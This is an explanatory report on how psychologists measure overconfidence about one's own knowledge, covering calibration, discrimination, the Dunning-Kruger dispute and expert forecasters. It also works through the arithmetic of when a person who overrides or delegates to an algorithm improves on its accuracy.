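# Overconfidence about one's own knowledge, and when people can improve on an algorithm

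## What is overconfidence about one's own knowledge, and how is it measured?

Overconfidence about one's own knowledge is the belief that one's answers, rank or estimates are better than they are. Psychologists have studied it for about half a century, usually by asking people questions and how sure they are of each answer, then comparing their confidence with how often they are right. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, list wars, strikes, lawsuits, failed businesses and stock market bubbles among the things researchers have tried to explain with it.

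Overconfidence also matters to anyone who works with an algorithm, meaning any fixed or learned procedure that gives a prediction, from a two-variable formula to a language model. For example, a bank employee who checks transactions for fraud might have an algorithm that is right more often than she is. If she always accepts its answer, she will be exactly as accurate as it is. To do better, she can override the algorithm in some cases, meaning that her final answer differs from the algorithm's. Or she can decide some cases herself and delegate others (to delegate is to pass a single case to the other party). Either way, she must pick out the cases in which she is more likely than the algorithm to be right, before anyone knows the answer.

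Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, describe how an underconfident worker defers to a poor algorithm even when she has better information, while an overconfident worker overrides an excellent one when she should defer. To avoid both errors, a worker needs to judge fairly accurately how likely she is to be right on each case. Researchers measure the accuracy of these judgments in several ways, and a person can do well on one measure and badly on another.

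### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

Moore and Healy distinguish three errors that have all been called "overconfidence". Overestimation is thinking too well of one's own performance, as when a student believes she got five questions right on a ten-question quiz but got three. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high among others, as when a student thinks her score is the best in the class but half the class did better. Overprecision is being too certain that a belief is accurate. Researchers usually test for it by asking people to estimate a quantity, such as the length of the Nile, and to give a range they are 90% sure contains the true figure. Over many such questions, the ranges are too narrow if they contain the true figure less than about 90% of the time.

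Overestimation is a plain subtraction, expected score minus actual score. Overplacement needs a correction, because a person who thinks she is better than others may well be right. The formula that Moore and Healy use is:

overplacement = (own expected score − other's expected score) − (own actual score − other's actual score)

Suppose a student expects to score 5 on a quiz and expects a classmate to score 7, but both score 3. She has overestimated her own score by 2, yet her overplacement is (5 − 7) − (3 − 3) = −2, because she expected to do worse than the classmate and they tied. She is overconfident about her score but underconfident about her rank. A claim that people are overconfident is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which error the researchers measured.

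To measure overprecision about a score, Moore and Healy asked each participant to divide 100% probability among the possible scores on a ten-question quiz, from 0 to 10. The average of this distribution is the participant's expected score, and subtracting the actual score from it gives overestimation. A narrower distribution means the participant is more certain. Participants were paid under a rule that earns them the most on average if they report their beliefs honestly.

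Most research has not separated these two errors. About three quarters of the overestimation studies that Moore and Healy found asked people how confident they were in single answers. One well-known question is whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. Someone who answers "a liqueur" with more certainty than her knowledge warrants overestimates her performance on that question and is also too certain of a belief, and researchers cannot use her answer to distinguish the two errors. She also cannot be too sure that she got the question wrong, because she would then have picked the other option.

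This confusion does little harm to a person deciding whether to overrule an algorithm. She needs the probability that her own answer is right, and an estimate that is too high misleads her in the same way whatever its cause. In this report, "overconfidence" alone therefore means average confidence above accuracy. Overplacement can mislead her in a different way. Caplin and colleagues told their participants that the AI was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the most skilled. A participant who wrongly counted herself among the most skilled would have a reason to ignore the AI.

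### Calibration and net confidence

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1981), in *The Effects of Gender and Instructions on Calibration*, used the classic form of the single-answer test. Participants answered 200 general-knowledge questions with two possible answers each, such as whether the spleen filters blood or lymph. After choosing each answer, they wrote the probability that it was right, from 0.5 for a guess to 1.0 for certainty. The scale starts at 0.5 because someone who thinks an answer is probably wrong should choose the other one.

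Caplin and colleagues obtained the answer and the confidence from a single number. Participants saw a photograph of a face and moved a slider to give the probability, *b*, that the person in it was over 21. A *b* above one half counts as the answer "over 21" and a *b* below one half as "under 21". The confidence in that answer is:

confidence = max(*b*, 1 − *b*)

A participant who puts the probability at 0.2 has thus answered "under 21" with a confidence of 0.8. Accuracy is the share of answers that fall on the right side of one half, with a *b* of exactly 0.5 counting as half a right answer. Over a whole set of questions,

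net confidence = mean confidence − accuracy

Net confidence is a person's average confidence minus the proportion of questions they answer correctly. A positive value indicates overconfidence, and a negative value indicates underconfidence. For example, someone whose confidence averages 0.80 and who is right on 65% of the questions has a net confidence of +0.15.

Calibration is a stricter standard than a net confidence of zero. A person is calibrated if the share of answers that are right matches their stated confidence at each level, so that about 70% of the answers they give 70% confidence are right. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff explained this to some of their participants with two invented people, Paul and Baruch, who each answer 100 questions and get 72 right. Paul is perfectly calibrated. He is right on 15 of the 30 answers to which he gives 50%, 7 of the 10 to which he gives 70%, and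 all 20 of which he is certain, and the other levels match in the same way. Baruch uses each level as often as Paul, so his net confidence is also zero, but he is right on 18 of the 30 answers to which he gives 50% (60%) and only 16 of the 20 of which he is certain (80%). He is underconfident when he says he is guessing and overconfident when he says he is certain.

Baruch's average confidence is 72%, the same as his accuracy, so his net confidence is zero. His underconfidence at the bottom of the scale cancels his overconfidence at the top. In their main analysis, Caplin and colleagues define calibration by how far a person's net confidence is from zero, so Baruch would count as perfectly calibrated. (They repeat the analysis with other definitions in an appendix.) Lichtenstein and Fischhoff take the gap between confidence and the share of answers that are right at each confidence level,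 square it, and average the squares, weighting each level by its number of answers. Paul scores 0 on this measure and Baruch about 0.018. They would call a person "pretty well calibrated" only below 0.010. With an algorithm that is right 90% of the time, Baruch would go wrong on exactly the answers he is most sure of.

### Discrimination, and which cases to keep

Perfect calibration does not guarantee good discrimination, which is how much higher a person's confidence is on right answers than on wrong ones. Psychologists also call this metacognitive sensitivity. Suppose three people answer the same ten questions and each gets seven right. A reports 90% confidence on every question. B reports 90% on five questions and gets all five right, and reports 50% on the other five and gets two right. C reports 70% on every question.

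| Person | Right answers | Mean confidence | Net confidence | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 of 10 | 0.90 | +0.20 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B | 7 of 10 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| C | 7 of 10 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Now give all three an algorithm that they know to be right 80% of the time, and let each keep a case only where his or her own confidence is above 80%. A keeps all ten cases and ends with seven right, fewer than the algorithm would be expected to get. C delegates all ten and is exactly as accurate as the algorithm. C's calibration has prevented A's mistake, but it gives C no way of telling one case from another. Only B can tell which cases to keep, and B keeps the five that B got right. (Whether B then does better than the algorithm alone depends on how the algorithm would have done on those five.)

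Ten questions are far too few to judge a real person's calibration. B got all five answers right at 90% confidence and two of five right at 50%, so B is not perfectly calibrated at either level, but with so few answers these gaps could easily be luck. Caplin and colleagues used 160 photographs per participant, partly for this reason.

Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, warn against measuring discrimination by the correlation between confidence and being right, because the correlation also shifts with a person's general tendency to give high or low ratings. One alternative they discuss is the area under the type 2 ROC curve. To draw the curve, the researcher picks a level of confidence as a cut-off, works out the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers that lie above it, and plots one share against the other, repeating this for every cut-off. An area of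 0.5 means no discrimination, and an area of 1 means that every right answer had higher confidence than every wrong one. B has an area of about 0.86. A and C both have an area of 0.5, although their net confidence differs by 0.20.

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability of being right and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. A scores 0.25, the same as if A had said 50% every time, while C scores 0.21 and B scores 0.13.

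Fleming and Lau also show how to split the score into parts. One part depends only on how many answers were right, and it is 0.21 for all three people. Miscalibration adds 0.04 to A's score and 0.01 to B's. Resolution, the degree to which the share of right answers differs between levels of confidence, subtracts 0.09 from B's score. For C, miscalibration and resolution are both zero.

A person can also discriminate well and be badly calibrated. In an example from Fleming and Lau, someone answers 60% of a set of questions correctly and reports 90% confidence in every right answer and 80% in every wrong one. Her confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, yet her net confidence is +0.26. If she could delegate cases to an algorithm that is right 75% of the time, she would keep them all, including those she gets wrong, because her confidence is always above 75%. This is fairly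 easy to correct, since she, or someone who had seen her record, could learn to treat 80% as a sign that she is wrong. A could likewise learn to read 90% as 70%, and would then delegate all ten cases and be as accurate as the algorithm, as C is. But no adjustment could show A or C which cases to keep, because their confidence never varies.

Metaknowledge, knowing which of one's answers are likely to be right, includes both calibration and discrimination. In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) use the word to mean the ability to assess one's own capabilities. They base a delegation rule on it, in which a person keeps a case when certain of the answer and delegates it when uncertain. They point out that delegating a case the person would have got wrong cannot do harm, however weak the other party is. Harm comes when a person is certain of a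 wrong answer, or uncertain of a right one that the algorithm then gets wrong.

Discrimination depends partly on skill at the task. Someone who answers entirely by chance cannot tell right answers from wrong, because the right ones are flukes, and the same person will usually seem to discriminate better on an easy task than on a hard one. Fleming and Lau therefore distinguish discrimination from metacognitive efficiency, which is discrimination relative to what a person's performance on the task would allow. When a study asks only for a single overall rating, such as how good one's memory is on a scale from 1 to 10, a gap between that rating and a test result may come from reluctance to rate oneself poorly or from a real failure to recognize one's mistakes. Researchers can tell which only by asking people how confident they are in each of many answers.

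### Complementarity and augmentation

Researchers who ask whether a person and an algorithm do better together may mean either of two things. Complementarity means that the two together are more accurate than either alone. Augmentation means that the two together are more accurate than the person alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call complementarity "human-AI synergy" and augmentation "human augmentation".

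Augmentation is easier to achieve than complementarity when the algorithm is more accurate than the person. Suppose a person is right on 70% of cases, the algorithm on 80%, and the person with the algorithm on 76%. This is augmentation because the algorithm has helped the person, but the combined result is worse than the algorithm's, so an employer who cared only about accuracy would use the algorithm alone. The person could achieve augmentation with no metaknowledge by copying the algorithm on every case, but copying can never produce complementarity. If the person is more accurate than the algorithm, the two tests are the same, because both require beating the person's own accuracy.

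Fügener and colleagues name three conditions for delegation to produce complementarity. The person and the algorithm must have different strengths, whichever one delegates must recognise which cases suit the other better, and it must act on that judgement. A person needs metaknowledge to meet the second condition.

Many studies nonetheless report only augmentation, and Vaccaro and colleagues accept that it is sometimes the right measure. When law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, a person must make the decisions, so it is more useful to measure how much the algorithm improves them.

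## How overconfident are people, and who is most so?

In most laboratory tests, people are more confident than they are accurate. No single figure describes the gap, because its size depends so much on how hard the questions are and how researchers ask about confidence. On easy questions, many people are underconfident.

### Calibration curves and the hard-easy effect

*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1982) reviewed the research up to 1980. In a typical study, researchers sorted people's answers to two-choice questions by stated confidence and plotted the share of correct answers at each confidence level. Psychologists call this plot a calibration curve. A perfectly calibrated person's curve is a diagonal line. A person is overconfident where the curve lies below the diagonal and underconfident where it lies above.

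People's accuracy usually rises too slowly as their confidence increases. They are right on about half of the answers they call guesses, as they should be, but wrong on far too many of the answers they call certain. In 1977 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein let participants give odds instead of percentages, so that they could express very high confidence. Answers given odds of 1,000 to 1 should be wrong about once in a thousand times, but participants were wrong on between 12% and 19% of them. An algorithm with 90% accuracy would have beaten many of them even on the answers they were almost sure of.

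Overconfidence is greatest on hard questions. In another study from 1977, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff showed people drawings by children and asked whether each child was European or Asian. Participants were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance, yet their average confidence was 68%. When Lichtenstein and Fischhoff compared questions of different difficulty, they found a pattern called the hard-easy effect, in which overconfidence shrank as accuracy rose and people became underconfident once they were right on more than about 80% of the questions.

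Some of the hard-easy effect comes from the scale itself. On a question that everyone gets right, any hesitation counts as underconfidence, because nobody can report more than 100%. On questions that people get right only half the time, any confidence above the bottom of the scale counts as overconfidence. A person who gave 70% to every answer would show a strong effect only because she did not notice how difficult the questions were.

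Measured overconfidence also depends on how the questions are chosen. Rome is further north than New York, but most people would guess the opposite because New York has colder winters. A test full of such questions will show a lot of overconfidence among people whose rule of thumb (colder cities are further north) usually works. In 2000 Juslin, Winman and Olsson compared studies that used hand-picked questions with studies that drew them at random from a natural set, such as all pairs of large cities. Average overconfidence was about 9 percentage points with hand-picked questions and about 1 point with random ones.

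This objection weakens the claim that people are overconfident in general. It is less reassuring for someone deciding when to overrule an algorithm, because she is tempted to do so when her own impression conflicts with the algorithm's answer. Those cases are not a random sample, and a misleading impression is one common reason for the conflict.

### Overrating one's score while underrating one's rank

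The hard-easy effect reverses when people compare themselves with others. On hard tasks, people overrate their own scores but think they did worse than others. Moore and Healy cite studies in which people rated themselves below the median at juggling and riding a unicycle. In another study, participants gave themselves, on average, only a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon, although the average chance must be about 50%. On easy tasks such as driving, people underrate their performance but think they are better than most.

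Moore and Healy attribute both patterns to a lack of information. Someone who has just taken a quiz has only a rough idea of how well she did, and knows even less about how others did. She should therefore move her estimate of her own score towards what she expected before the quiz, and move her estimate of other people's scores even closer to what she expected.

In their model, a person's score is *S* + *L*, where *S* is the average score on the quiz and *L* is her own luck or skill relative to others. Before the quiz she expects an average of *m*. Afterwards she has a feeling *y* about her score, which is right on average but contains some error *E*. If the three quantities are independent and normally distributed, with variances *vS*, *vL* and *vE*, the best estimates she can make are:

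expected own score = *m* + [(*vS* + *vL*) / (*vS* + *vL* + *vE*)] × (*y* − *m*)

expected score of others = *m* + [*vS* / (*vS* + *vL* + *vE*)] × (*y* − *m*)

The fraction is smaller for other people's scores because her feeling about her own score is evidence about theirs only to the extent that it reflects the quiz's difficulty. Suppose she expected an average of 5 out of 10, and the variances are 4, 2 and 2. The fractions are 0.75 for her own score and 0.5 for the others'. If the quiz is very hard, everyone scores 1, and her feeling is accurate, then *y* is 1. She estimates her own score at 5 − 3 = 2 and the others' at 5 − 2 = 3, so she overestimates her score by one point and believes she did worse than the others when they all tied. If the quiz is very easy and everyone scores 9, she estimates 8 for herself and 7 for the others, so she underestimates her score and overestimates her rank.

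The student in this example makes the best use of poor information, yet a researcher who knows the true scores sees errors in both directions. These errors don't require vanity or faulty reasoning. In *Unpacking Overconfident Behavior When Betting on Oneself*, Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Gutierrez (2023) found the predicted pattern in an experiment. People were more optimistic about their rank and more pessimistic about their score on easy tasks than on hard ones.

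The model does not explain overprecision, which is also harder to reverse. Moore and Healy report that people's 90% ranges contain the true figure less than half the time. Changing the form of the question makes the error larger or smaller, but did not produce underprecision in the studies they reviewed. In 2024 Soll, Palley, Klayman and Moore studied how people spread 100% probability over the possible values of a quantity. People who knew less recognised this and spread their probabilities more widely, but not by enough.

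Some earlier research suggested that people become less overprecise when they have to think through the whole range of possible outcomes. Hu and Simmons (2023) expected to confirm this but found the opposite. In ten studies, participants predicted sports results or other people's preferences, then showed their confidence through ratings, probabilities or bets. Those who had first written down how likely they thought each possible outcome was were usually more overconfident, apparently because the exercise reinforced what they already believed.

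### Are the least skilled the most overconfident?

The best-known answer to who is most overconfident comes from Kruger and Dunning's *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), which reported four studies testing Cornell University students on humour, logic and grammar. In the humour test, students rated how funny a set of jokes was, and their ratings were compared with those of professional comedians. The students also estimated their percentile, the percentage of their fellow students who had done worse. Those in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but put themselves at the 62nd.

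Kruger and Dunning argued that writing a grammatical sentence and recognizing one take much the same knowledge, so these students, who lacked it, made mistakes and also failed to see them. To test this idea, they asked students from the top and bottom quarters to mark five other students' tests some weeks after the grammar test. The bottom quarter marked less accurately, and seeing better work did not lead them to lower their estimates of themselves. In a study of logic, Kruger and Dunning gave half of the participants a short lesson. The weakest students who took it became better at judging which of their answers were right, and they lowered their estimates of their own ability.

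Critics reply that the famous graph, which plots average self-estimates against average scores for each quarter of the test-takers, would look much the same if everyone were equally bad at judging themselves. Fortune (2023) published a version of this argument with figures from one of the tests, in which the lowest scorers put themselves at the 62nd percentile and the highest at the 68th. A simple model can reproduce those two figures in three steps.

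If people had no idea how they did, their guesses about their percentile would vary but average 50 in every quarter of the score ranking. The bottom quarter, whose true average is 12.5 by definition, would therefore overestimate by 37.5 points, and the top quarter would underestimate by the same amount. This is regression to the mean. When two measures are only weakly related, people who are extreme on one are on average much less extreme on the other.

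Next, suppose that everyone thinks a little too well of themselves and adds 15 points to their guess. Psychologists call this the better-than-average effect. The average guess becomes 65 in every quarter, so the bottom quarter's error grows and the top quarter's shrinks. Finally, suppose that everyone also has the same small amount of self-knowledge, so that each extra 25 points of true percentile raises the guess by 2 points.

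| | Bottom quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True average percentile | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 | 87.5 |
| Guess with no self-knowledge | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Guess with 15 points added | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Guess with slight self-knowledge | 62 | 64 | 66 | 68 |
| Error in the last guess | +49.5 | +26.5 | +3.5 | −19.5 |

The last guesses match the published figures for the top and bottom quarters, although in the model the weakest students have exactly as much insight as the strongest. Luck on the test adds to the effect. Some students in the bottom quarter were unlucky, so their estimates look less accurate than they would if compared with scores on a longer test.

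Regression to the mean has misled researchers in related work on children. Earlier studies had reported that highly overconfident children's performance declines less over a memory task than other children's, which suggested that overconfidence helped them learn. *Does Overconfidence Really Confer Adaptive Benefits to Children's Learning?* replicated this pattern with 30 children aged 6 to 8 and, with the help of a computer simulation, traced it to regression and to how researchers had selected the children.

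In 2020 Gignac and Zajenkowski proposed two ways to test between the explanations. If less able people judge themselves less accurately, their self-estimates should scatter more widely around the general trend than those of able people. The trend should also curve, because self-estimates would follow ability closely among able people and hardly at all among the rest. Gignac and Zajenkowski asked 929 members of the public to rate their own intelligence and take a standard test of reasoning with abstract patterns. They found no significant difference in scatter, and the trend was essentially a straight line. They concluded that the effect is mostly a statistical artefact, though it may exist to a smaller degree for some skills.

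Their test is limited because it relies on a single overall self-rating, whereas Kruger and Dunning's explanation is about failing to recognize mistakes. In 2021 Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths examined that explanation more directly. They repeated the grammar and logic studies with far larger samples and built a model of a person who estimates her score rationally from her sense of whether each answer was right. In the model, the lowest scorers overestimated their scores the most even when everyone was equally good at judging their answers. But the model fitted the data better when low scorers were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

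In *The Metacognitive Advantage of Deliberative Thinkers*, Mata, Ferreira and Sherman found across seven studies that people who reason through a problem judge their own performance more accurately than people who go with their first intuition. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Someone who answers that the ball costs ten cents usually has no other answer in mind. Someone who works out that it costs five cents has normally also thought of ten cents and rejected it, so she has a reason for her confidence.

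In 2006 Burson, Larrick and Klayman showed that on sufficiently hard tasks the best performers misjudge their rank more than the worst do. Nearly everyone assumes they did badly on such tasks compared with others, which is true of the weakest performers. Moore and Healy's model also predicts this pattern.

Two findings hold despite the dispute. Low scorers overestimate themselves more than high scorers do in absolute terms, and this hurts a person who is about to overrule an algorithm, whatever the cause. Low scorers also seem to be somewhat worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. This second difference matters more when people choose which cases to decide themselves, but it is much smaller than the famous graph suggests. The bottom quarter thought they were a little above average and usually rated themselves slightly lower than the top quarter rated themselves, so the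 data never supported the popular claim that the ignorant believe they are the best.

### Is overconfidence a stable trait?

Researchers disagree about whether some people are overconfident in whatever they do. If some are, an employer could test for it once and give those people less freedom to overrule an algorithm.

In *Individual differences in overconfidence*, Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026) argue that some people are consistently more overconfident than others. They measured overestimation, overplacement and overprecision in the same respondents, across several subjects and at different times. Single measures of overconfidence correlate only modestly with one another, but when the researchers analysed many measures together, using methods from personality psychology, they found a common factor, "core overconfidence", that was stable over both short and long periods. This factor correlated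 with narcissism and with actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to consider evidence against one's own views.

Another group of researchers reached the opposite conclusion from preregistered studies in 2023 and 2024. They asked 381 baseball fans to predict the winners of ten games, solve ten abstract puzzles and guess the weights of ten people from photographs. After each task, the fans estimated their own score and everyone else's. A person's overestimation on one task had an average correlation of only 0.12 with their overestimation on another, and the average correlation for overplacement was 0.10. When 138 of the fans returned ten months later, their overconfidence on the same type of task correlated only weakly to moderately with its earlier value.

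The task mattered far more than the person. On their return, the fans thought they had guessed 5.2 of the ten weights to within ten pounds, when the true average was 1.6. They also tried to identify ten blurred images, choosing between two options each time, and thought they had got 2.4 right when they had got 5.6. The same people were thus wildly overconfident and wildly underconfident in a single session. (Anyone guessing at random would expect to get five of the images right, so some fans may have misunderstood what they were estimating.)

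Overprecision looked more stable, with an average correlation of 0.68 between tasks. The researchers measured it by comparing how widely each person spread 100% probability over other people's possible scores with the true spread of those scores. The true spread is the same for everyone on a given task, so the correlation shows that people who give narrow distributions on one task tend to give narrow ones on another, not that they are consistently too certain. On average, these participants were not certain enough. In a later study, the researchers measured certainty about one's own score in four ways, including a bet with real money. The average correlation between these measures was 0.11, compared with 0.46 in simulated data for people with coherent beliefs and equally noisy answers.

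These results conflict less than they seem to, because a weak signal becomes reliable when researchers average enough of it. If measures from different tasks have an average correlation of *r*, the reliability of an average over *k* tasks is:

reliability = *kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

When *r* is 0.12, three tasks give a reliability of 0.29, ten give 0.58, and about thirty give 0.80, which testers often require of a good scale. So even if people have a general tendency to overestimate themselves, it can be of little use for predicting how overconfident someone will be in a particular job.

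Researchers who think overconfidence is a general trait have also tried to measure it with tasks that require almost no skill. Binnendyk and Pennycook (2024), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, developed the blurred-image test. People's estimates of their scores were unrelated to their real scores, so Binnendyk and Pennycook attribute the differences in these estimates to general overconfidence. The test gave more consistent results when repeated than their tests of reasoning and numeracy.

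Two research teams with opposing views then agreed in advance on a set of critical tests. *Is Overconfidence a Trait?* reports the results from 942 American adults who did several new tasks in which performance was supposed to be random. Those who thought they had done well on one task tended to think so on the others, and the authors conclude that overconfidence "might be a trait". This is good evidence for a general tendency to feel confident without grounds, but weaker evidence about the gap between confidence and accuracy in work that requires skill, where a confident person may also be good.

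In the first session with the baseball fans, men rated themselves above other participants more than women did on all three tasks. But the men were better at predicting the games and solving the puzzles, so they overrated their rank more than women only when guessing weights. When the researchers repeated the tasks, most of the links they had found between overconfidence and personality did not reappear clearly, although the second sample was much smaller. The link with actively open-minded thinking was the most consistent, but it also varied.

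A twin study also suggests that inborn differences play a limited role in overconfidence. Tymula and colleagues (2025), in *Heritability of different measures of overconfidence*, studied 1,120 twins and estimated that genes account for about 19% of the differences between people in overestimation and about 17% in overplacement. They attribute most of the rest to experiences that twins do not share, but in twin studies that category also includes measurement error, which is large for a single test of overconfidence.

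How confident someone seems in general may be a poor guide to when to trust her, even if her confidence in particular answers is informative. In *Confident judgments of (mis)information veracity are more, rather than less, accurate*, Banerjee, Rocklage and colleagues (2026) asked 503 people to judge whether news headlines were true. Confidence in a specific judgement went with greater accuracy, but confidence in one's abilities in general went with lower accuracy.

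### Experts and forecasters

Experience improves calibration in some professions but does little in others. Lichtenstein and colleagues found that weather forecasters, who had typically spent several years giving probabilities, were quite well calibrated. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain learns the next day whether it rained, and gets this feedback hundreds of times a year.

Doctors in a 1981 study by Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead were at the other extreme. They examined patients who had a cough and estimated each one's probability of having pneumonia, before X-rays showed who had it. Fewer than one in five of the patients given the highest probabilities, close to 90%, had pneumonia. The doctors may have deliberately leaned towards the more dangerous diagnosis, since missing pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. Even so, their estimates would badly mislead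 anyone who used them to decide between a doctor's opinion and an algorithm's.

Political experts rarely get feedback as clear as a weather forecaster's. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports the results of tens of thousands of predictions that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected over about two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. About 15% of the events the experts called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they called certain did not. Specialists predicted events in their own field little better than experts from other fields did. Experts who explained the world through one big idea were the most overconfident, especially in long-range predictions about their own specialty, while those who drew on many ideas were better calibrated.

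People can remain overconfident despite years of good feedback. Competitive chess players have an official rating, which changes with their results and predicts how they will do against any other rated player. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* reports on 3,388 rated players from 22 countries, who had played in tournaments for an average of 18.8 years. On average, the players claimed that their true ability was 89 points above their rating. By the rating formula, a player with an 89-point advantage should score about 63%, so these players in effect expected to beat equally rated opponents comfortably. A rating can lag behind the ability of someone who is improving, but a year later only about 11% of the overconfident players had reached the level they claimed. The lowest-rated players overestimated themselves most, and the top players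 were close to calibrated.

Judging your own strength at chess is also different from forecasting the chance of rain. A chess player has no particular reason to judge herself accurately and can explain away each defeat, while a forecaster who is scored on the probability she gives each event has more to lose by fooling herself. *Desire for status is positively associated with overconfidence* (2026) replicates an earlier finding that people who want status more tend to be more overconfident, which suggests another reason a flattering self-image might survive contrary evidence.

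The largest test of calibration under those conditions comes from a forecasting tournament that the American intelligence services sponsored from 2011. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for hundreds of world events, such as whether a leader would lose office by a certain date. They could revise their forecasts as news came in, and the organizers scored every one. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Don Moore and colleagues, 2017) analysed three years of the data and found that average confidence exceeded accuracy by only about 3 percentage points, with most of the excess in the most confident forecasts. Confidence and accuracy rose at about the same rate as events drew nearer.

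The organizers had assigned some forecasters to teams and given some a short course in probabilistic reasoning. Training reduced overconfidence, and working in teams improved accuracy. Among forecasters who had both, overconfidence fell to about 1 point. Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out in these averages, and the participants were volunteers with an unusual interest in world events. Still, most were amateurs, and they faced questions much like those that Tetlock's experts had answered badly.

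The organizers also picked out the most accurate 2% of forecasters each year, called them "superforecasters", and put them in teams. They largely kept their lead the next year, though regression to the mean would have reduced it to the extent that it came from luck. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that the superforecasters' calibration was close to perfect over two years, and that they could usefully distinguish a 62% chance from a 67% one. The superforecasters tended to have wide general knowledge, enjoy hard thinking, and adjust their forecasts sensitively in response to new information.

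## When can a person improve on an algorithm in principle?

A person can improve on an algorithm by using private information, meaning relevant facts that the person has and the algorithm lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in the 1950s. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the formula, because the injury will almost certainly stop him from going. Broken legs are so rare that the formula's makers had no reason to include them.

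Few exceptions are as clear as a broken leg. The professor might instead have a sore ankle, or have seemed tired at lunch. Someone who overrules the formula for every such detail will do so on many nights when he goes to the cinema. She will still improve on the formula only if enough of her overrides are right.

### How often must an override be right?

On a yes/no question, an override is right exactly when the algorithm is wrong. Each right override therefore adds one correct answer to the algorithm's total, each wrong one takes one away, and the remaining cases stay as they were. Let *o* be the share of all cases that the person overrides and *p* the share of those overrides that are right. Then:

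team accuracy − algorithm accuracy = *op* − *o*(1 − *p*) = *o*(2*p* − 1)

A person improves on an algorithm if more than half of her overrides are right. This threshold doesn't depend on the algorithm's accuracy, but it is harder to reach when the algorithm is more accurate. If the algorithm is right in 95% of cases, someone who picks cases to override at random will be right in only 5% of the cases she overrides.

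*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) illustrates how much accuracy depends on which of an AI's answers people override. Suppose an AI is right two thirds of the time and people override it in a third of cases. Their accuracy is 100% if they override only its mistakes, but 33% if they override only its correct answers.

Now take 1,000 yes/no cases in which the person alone would be right 700 times and the algorithm alone 800 times.

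| | Algorithm right | Algorithm wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 600 | 100 |
| **Person wrong** | 200 | 100 |

The two disagree in 300 cases. If the person settled every disagreement correctly, the team would get 900 right. This is the maximum, because in the other 100 cases both give the same wrong answer and nothing prompts the person to change it.

Suppose she overrides the algorithm 90 times and is right in 60 of them. She gains 60 correct answers and loses 30, so the team gets 830 right. The formula gives the same improvement, 0.09 × (2 × 0.667 − 1) = +0.03. An overconfident person might override the algorithm 180 times and be right in 80 of them. He gains 80 correct answers and loses 100, so the team gets 780 right.

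The overconfident person caught 80 of the algorithm's mistakes and she caught 60, but he made 90 more overrides than she did. The other 70 of those extra overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one, so an employer who counted only the mistakes caught would wrongly think him the better partner. He still did better than the 700 he would have got right alone, so this is augmentation without complementarity.

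The formula changes when a question has more than two possible answers, because the person can then replace one wrong answer with another. If *q* is the share of overrides in which the algorithm had been right, the gain is *o*(*p* − *q*). The person therefore improves on the algorithm if she is right more often than it was in the cases she overrides, even if she is right in fewer than half of them. However, she also has more wrong answers to choose from. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who rejected a wrong AI suggestion found the right answer only 28.9% of the time.

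A similar rule applies when the person decides some cases herself without seeing the algorithm's answers. If she keeps a share *k* of all cases and gets a share *h* of them right, and the algorithm would have got a share *a* of those same cases right, the gain in overall accuracy is *k*(*h* − *a*). The gain therefore depends on the algorithm's accuracy on the cases she keeps, not on its average accuracy. An algorithm that is right on 80% of all cases might be right on 95% of the easy ones. If she keeps the easy cases because she feels surest about them, and gets 90% of them right, she lowers overall accuracy even though her 90% is well above the algorithm's average.

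### How overconfidence leads to a bad override

The effect of overconfidence is easiest to see in a single disagreement. Suppose a person and an algorithm give different answers to a yes-or-no question, and "yes" and "no" were equally likely beforehand. Their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. The person is right on 70% of such cases but thinks she is right on 85%. The algorithm is right on 80%, and she knows it.

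They disagree, so exactly one of them is right. The chance that she is right and the algorithm wrong is 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14, and the chance that she is wrong and the algorithm right is 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24. These add up to 0.38, so she is right in 0.14/0.38, or 37%, of such disagreements. Using her inflated figure of 0.85, she gets 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.17 against 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12, concludes that she has a 59% chance of being right, and overrides the algorithm. Over 100 disagreements like this one, she would be right about 37 times and wrong about 63, leaving the team with about 26 fewer right answers than the algorithm alone.

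Under these assumptions, a person should override the algorithm when she is more likely than it is to be right on such cases. Overconfidence does harm only when the algorithm's accuracy lies between her true accuracy and her stated confidence. If she is right 70% of the time but 85% confident, she would wrongly override an algorithm that is right 80% of the time. She should still override one that is right 60% of the time, and she would not override one that is right 90% of the time, because 90% exceeds even her inflated confidence.

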